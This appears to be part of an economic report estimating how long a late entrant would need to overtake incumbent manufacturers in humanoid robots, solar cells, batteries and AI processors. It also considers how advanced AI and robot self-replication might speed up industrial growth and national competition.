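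### Many robots, little work

Humanoid robot output is still growing at the rate that Denain and Rivière called anomalous. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Южаков, the founder of a Russian robot maker, in *Почему человекоподобные роботы плохо продаются*. China's Agibot shipped 5,000 in three months, as many as in its first three years, according to Koetsier in *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months*.

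Full-year forecasts for 2026 differ widely. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 humanoids to ship worldwide, but an official at China's industry ministry expected the country alone to build more than 100,000. If both are right, about half of the new robots would be unsold. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Estimates for 2025 range from Denain and Rivière's 16,000 to Bank of America's 20,000, and HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* notes that companies don't agree on what counts as a humanoid or a shipment.

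Few of these robots do useful work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research or data collection, and only 5% to warehouses. At a state-funded training centre in Liuzhou, people guide more than 100 humanoids through simple tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced one may need 50. The robots work at about a fifth of human speed.

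Factories can buy conventional industrial robots, which work better than humanoids. Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing uses them to automate about 91% of its assembly processes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تراهن على «الروبوتات البشرية» قبل نضج السوق*. Many industrial customers want a robot to work 99.99% of the time because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. A factory loses about 5 hours a month at 99% reliability, compared with 3 minutes at 99.99%. Agility, which makes humanoids, says its robots have reached 99.99% in a few specific tasks, but not in general-purpose work.

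Governments supply much of the demand. Reuters found that Chinese state bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier and $6 million in the same period of 2024. The state-owned power company State Grid plans to spend another $1 billion on humanoids, robot dogs and two-armed robots. For comparison, Morgan Stanley estimates the whole Chinese humanoid market at $2 billion for the year.

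China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, is worried too. In November 2025 it warned that the country's more than 150 humanoid makers were crowding in before the technology was ready. At a press conference in August 2026, it told robot firms to avoid "blind expansion" (Yicai Global, *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality*) and urged local governments to build on their own industrial strengths instead of following trends (Cheng, 2026, *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market*). Yet it also promised more public support for collecting training data (Global Times, 2026, *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions*). Cities ignored similar warnings about solar factories for years.

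Investors have become more cautious. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in August, but had lost over half their peak value by the end of September. In July the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, which closed one possible market for surplus robots. Analysts expect many Chinese makers to merge or fail, perhaps from late 2026 or 2027, when subsidies shrink.

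This evidence supports the objection that humanoid growth shows only how fast China can supply robots, not whether demand will last. Solar panels also depended on subsidies, but they produced electricity from their first day, whereas most subsidised humanoids produce training data, and nobody knows how much of it will turn into useful skills. Humanoid makers have a working body but not yet a working product, so they have not reached design availability in the sense used for the earlier industries.

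The early factories could still prove valuable. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank in New York, describes the waste in China's approach as part of how the country discovers which firms are any good. Robots in use also gather data for their makers, so the company that sells the most may learn the fastest. And if the first useful robots have wheels instead of legs, Chinese suppliers could supply much the same motors, batteries and gears for them, so they have less to lose from a change of design than the companies that assemble humanoids.

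## How long a late entrant would need

A rough estimate of how long a late entrant needs to overtake the incumbents is the sum of three periods. Once it has a working design, it has to obtain production equipment and learn the process (preparation), then build its first factories (construction). After that, its output has to grow faster than the incumbents' until it exceeds theirs (catch-up).

Overtaking time = preparation + construction + ln(R) / ln(m_e / m_i)

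R is the incumbents' yearly output divided by the entrant's when the entrant's first factories are running. The yearly growth multipliers of the entrant and the incumbents are m_e and m_i, so growth of 30% a year means a multiplier of 1.3. After t years, the ratio of the entrant's output to the incumbents' has grown by a factor of (m_e / m_i)^t. The entrant catches up when this factor equals R, and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time.

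Suppose the incumbents make 20 times as much as the entrant and multiply their output by 1.3 each year, while the entrant multiplies its output by 1.76, as Chinese solar firms did. The entrant then catches up in ln(20) / ln(1.76 / 1.3) = 3.00 / 0.303 = 9.9 years. If the entrant instead doubles its output every eight months (a multiplier of 2.83 a year) and the incumbents multiply theirs by 1.5 each year, it catches up in 4.7 years. The incumbents' growth rates in both examples are assumptions.

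The catch-up time depends less on the initial gap than on the growth rates. In the first example, doubling R to 40 adds only 2.3 years. But if the incumbents' output grew by 50% a year instead of 30%, the catch-up would take 18.7 years, and if it grew by 76% a year, the entrant would never catch up. If the entrant's output stands still while it prepares, the incumbents grow by another 30% in each year of waiting, which adds almost a year to the catch-up on top of the year spent waiting.

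### Checking the formula against history

Solar is a fair test of the formula because a forecaster could have used it in 2004. According to Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition*, China made 40 MW of solar cells that year and the rest of the world made 1,159 MW, so R was 29. The table shows what the formula would have predicted from growth rates in the preceding years.

| Years used to measure growth | China's multiplier | Rest of the world's multiplier | Predicted catch-up |
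|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | 2.37 | 1.47 | 7 years |
| 2002–2004 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 11 years |
| 2003–2004 | 3.08 | 1.57 | 5 years |

The catch-up actually took about six years, since China made 49% of the world's solar cells in 2010 and 60% in 2011. Some predictions were shorter than that and others longer. They vary widely because China made only 3 MW in 2001 and 10 MW in 2002, so a single new factory could change the growth rate. Forecasts for humanoid robots have the same weakness today.

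The multiplier of 1.76 would have given a worse answer, about 13 years. This is partly because Earth Policy Institute's figures imply that Chinese cell output grew by a factor of 2.06 a year between 2004 and 2013, faster than Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimated. Even 2.06 gives eight years, because growth was fastest at the beginning. Preparation and construction took little time in solar because Chinese firms could buy complete production lines from 2000 onward. Overtaking took about ten years in all, from 2000 until China passed the rest of the world.

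Batteries are a poorer test because sources disagree about the starting point. China made 0.8 GWh of car battery cells in 2014, 15% of the world total, according to the Department of Energy's *Japan Produced the Most Automotive Lithium-ion Batteries by Capacity in 2014* (2016). Yet *ESG Integration into Corporate Strategy Value Realization* (2025) gives China about 55% of the vehicle-battery market in 2015. For both to be right, the factor by which China's output grew that year would have to be seven times the factor for the rest of the world. The sources probably count different things. Estimates for lithium-ion cells in general vary too. pv magazine's *Panasonic largest li-ion battery cell producer* puts China's share at 36.8% in the first half of 2015, while Benchmark's *How the world reached 1 TWh of battery production* gives 59% for 2015.

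Some of the jump may be real. In 2014 China had 11.2 GWh of car-battery capacity built or under construction, 14 times its output. When subsidies and the whitelist brought customers, battery makers could raise output much faster than if they had needed to build every factory first.

Most of the time China took to overtake the incumbents in batteries came before this jump. Chinese firms began commercial production of lithium-ion cells around 2000, according to 42HOW's *Chinese Power Batteries*. So they took about 15 years to reach a majority in vehicle batteries, even using the earliest date for that majority, and more than 20 years to reach a lasting one.

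The formula can also fail because it assumes there is only one late entrant, and in batteries China followed Korea. 42HOW reports that Korean makers' share of the world battery market rose from 15% in 2005 to 39% in 2010. At that pace, they would have passed all other producers combined by about 2012. Samsung did overtake Panasonic in 2011, according to the IEA, but by pv magazine's count Korea's share was only 33.8% in the first half of 2015, slightly less than China's.

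### AI processors

For AI processors, R depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million. R is therefore less than 3 by number of chips, but roughly 30 to 50 by computing power.

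China's growth rate is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, or by a factor of 1.33 a year. Demand at home also limits growth. Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese AI-chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If Huawei won all of that market, its AI-chip revenue would grow by a factor of about 1.54 a year, or faster if it also exported.

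McGuire assumes faster growth for Huawei. In his middle case, its chip output rises 2.5-fold in 2026 and doubles in 2027. Nvidia's lead still grows, because it makes 50% more chips each year and each generation is much faster than the last. Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, falls from just under 3% to 1% by 2027. McGuire may overstate the fall, since he is arguing for export controls and Huawei has since brought forward its next processor. But Chinese chipmakers can't catch up while Nvidia's output of computing power grows faster than theirs.

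To catch up, China probably needs EUV machines, and the AI boom has to slow down. The table assumes that incumbents' growth falls to a factor of 1.3 a year and that Chinese chipmakers keep R from rising while they prepare. It also includes humanoid robots, where the late entrant would be a company outside China. Preparation and construction times are in years.

| Case | Preparation | Construction | R | m_e | m_i | Catch-up | Total |
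|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors, if EUV machines were on sale now | 1 | 2 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 11 |
| AI processors, Chinese EUV machine in 2030 | 4 | 2 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 14 |
| AI processors, Chinese EUV machine in 2033 | 7 | 3 | 50 | 1.76 | 1.3 | 12.9 | 23 |
| AI processors, no EUV machine | No known end | – | – | – | – | – | No known date |
| Humanoids, Chinese growth slows sharply | 0.5 | 0.75 | 19 | 2.83 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6 |
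| Humanoids, Chinese output doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 19 | 2.83 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Humanoids, Chinese output doubles every nine months | 1 | 2 | 19 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 25.5 | 28.5 |

For AI processors, the time China would need to catch up depends most on preparation. It would need 11 years if it bought EUV machines now, but would never catch up without them. Slow growth could also prevent China from catching up, but this is partly the same problem, because Chinese chipmakers can't expand quickly or improve their chips much without better machines.

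### Robots

For robots, the time a late entrant needs to catch up depends most on how fast the incumbents grow. An entrant can buy most of the machine tools it needs and convert a car factory in under a year. But Chinese firms made about 95% of the world's humanoids in 2025, which puts R at 19, and are still expanding very quickly. If Chinese firms doubled their output every nine months, even an entrant that doubled its own every eight months would need 25 years to catch up.

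Nobody can keep up such growth for 25 years, so in the last row the entrant would have to wait for Chinese growth to slow. Its best chance might be a new design. If the first useful robot turned out quite different from today's humanoids, existing output would matter less and R could be much closer to 1. Arguably, the time should not be counted yet, because humanoids have not reached design availability.

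### What advanced AI could change

All these estimates assume that people do the research and run the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, describes how physical production might speed up after AI can do most human thinking. It has three stages:

- AI systems direct human workers.
- Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories.
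- Very small machines build a wide range of things, a stage that Forethought calls nanotechnology.

Forethought expects this industrial growth to start later and proceed more slowly than the growth in AI's abilities. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, and data on how people do them is expensive to collect. Robot technology also improves more slowly than AI software. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to make millions of robots.

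#### Preparation and construction

AI could shorten preparation by suggesting better experiments and interpreting the results faster, but the experiments themselves would still take time. An Ascend processor takes about eight months to make, however quickly an AI system analyses it afterwards. Suppose developing an EUV machine takes seven years, and half of that time goes on making and testing parts. An AI system that did everything else instantly would cut the total to three and a half years, and only fewer or faster tests could reduce it further.

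Construction is already short, so there is less time to save there. If better planning let Western companies build as quickly as Chinese ones, they would save a year or so. AI may help more after the factory opens. Forethought imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do and give them advice. Northvolt lacked roughly this kind of guidance when its Chinese engineers had to go home.

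Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The first two figures come from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones, and the third is more of a guess.

A tenfold gain seems too high for factories whose machines are already busy. SMIC uses 97% of its capacity, so better-directed workers could help mainly by raising yield. Raising it from 40% to 100% would multiply output by 2.5.

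Even a real tenfold gain would help a late entrant overtake the incumbents only if they didn't get it too. In the first worked example, a tenfold gain for the entrant alone would cut R from 20 to 2 and save 7.6 years, but R would stay at 20 if both sides had the same gain.

#### Robots that build factories

Growth could speed up most once robots can build factories and other robots. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it, the doubling time might be about one year.

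It reaches this figure in two ways. The first starts with American manufacturers, which each year produce value equal to about half their physical capital. They could therefore double that capital in about two years if they made only more capital, and in a year or less if AI directed the work better, though that gain is uncertain. The second starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does $240,000 of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but new factories would add to the cost, as would building them quickly. After adjusting for these costs and for cheaper AI labour, the estimate is again about a year.

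Both calculations are very rough. Forethought itself concludes in one place that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Denain and Rivière also expect robots to speed up robot production, but only once the first few waves of production have put enough capable robots to work.

*The Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. Readers criticised it from both sides in an online discussion. One thought the estimate far too slow and saw no reason why superintelligent designers couldn't beat evolution. The author who replied accepted that, but pointed out that the estimates assume all output goes into making more robots. Today's economies reinvest only about 20%, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

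Another reader argued that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot, so costs would fall faster as output grew. The author instead expected a one-time gain, after which the industry would improve at the old rate. For example, if AI learned ten times as much per robot, the industry might reach a given speed with 10 billion robots rather than 100 billion.

Readers who thought the note's timeline was too fast pointed to energy and raw materials. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a factory that relied only on solar power could not copy itself faster than that. This limit matters less at first, when new factories can use existing power stations. Opening new mines is a more immediate problem. One reader cited average times of over a decade from exploration to a feasible project, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years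 to start production.

The author replied that slow construction doesn't have to limit growth. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years to build, companies can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. The arithmetic is right, but someone has to pay for those mines long before the customers exist. Silicon producers hesitated to invest that far ahead in the mid-2000s, and the solar industry ran short of silicon. Objections like this seem strongest for the first few doublings, which depend on today's mines and machines. The case for much faster growth mostly depends on technology that superintelligent AI has yet to invent.

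#### When incumbents get the same help

Incumbents can use AI too, and they have more factories to use it in. The table shows the first worked example under the assumption that AI halves the time a producer needs to double its output.

| Who gets AI help | Entrant's multiplier | Incumbents' multiplier | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.76 | 1.30 | 9.9 years |
| Both | 3.10 | 1.69 | 4.9 years |
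| Only the entrant | 3.10 | 1.30 | 3.5 years |
| Only the incumbents | 1.76 | 1.69 | 74 years |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the entrant, which was already growing faster, overtakes in half the time. If only the incumbents have AI's help, the entrant hardly gains on them.

The United States has advantages in both AI processors and the computing power to run advanced AI, so a lead in AI would mostly help the incumbents in those fields. In robots, where the incumbents are Chinese, an American lead in AI would help a late entrant, provided it could get enough motors and gears from outside China.

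### Would a lead in AI settle matters first?

Without AI help, the shortest estimated total is six years, for humanoids. A country that leads in AI might gain a decisive advantage in much less time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how this could happen through economic growth. If AI makes growth accelerate as an economy gets bigger, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could keep pulling away from everyone else.

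The most serious objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, and German factories would then make the new robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only if it made a determined effort to stop this copying.

In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant argued that a lead of six months might be enough. If the leader's AI develops technology 100 times faster than people do, six months of its work would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. If a rival needed months to copy a product, the copy would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

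The essay's author replied that rivals would also have AI, perhaps slightly worse, and could use it to copy faster. The leader would also need companies such as ASML and TSMC, which could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the rival. The other participant thought the leader could buy, hack or work around them.

For factories, the outcome depends largely on how much AI speeds up growth. If AI halves doubling times, a six-month lead in using it reduces the entrant's R from 20 to 13, and the entrant overtakes the incumbents less than three months sooner than if both had started using AI together. If AI made the entrant's growth ten times faster, the entrant could overtake in under seven months. But its output would have to double about every six weeks, and even the fastest Chinese factories take at least six months to build. A short lead in AI could therefore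 decide a manufacturing race only if AI also cut construction time to weeks.

A lead of several years could matter even if growth were much slower, and the leader could use that time for military or economic purposes that don't depend on making the most hardware. The trailing country can try to buy hardware it can't yet make. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 processors in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

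Both participants in the discussion accepted that a trailing country might catch up if AI progress levelled off early and industrial growth continued for many years. Everyone would then have similar AI, and the country with more factories, or faster-growing ones, would have the advantage. They disagreed about whether this was likely. The participant who thought a six-month lead could be enough expected AI progress and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader would already have most of the useful factories by the time its rivals had comparable AI.
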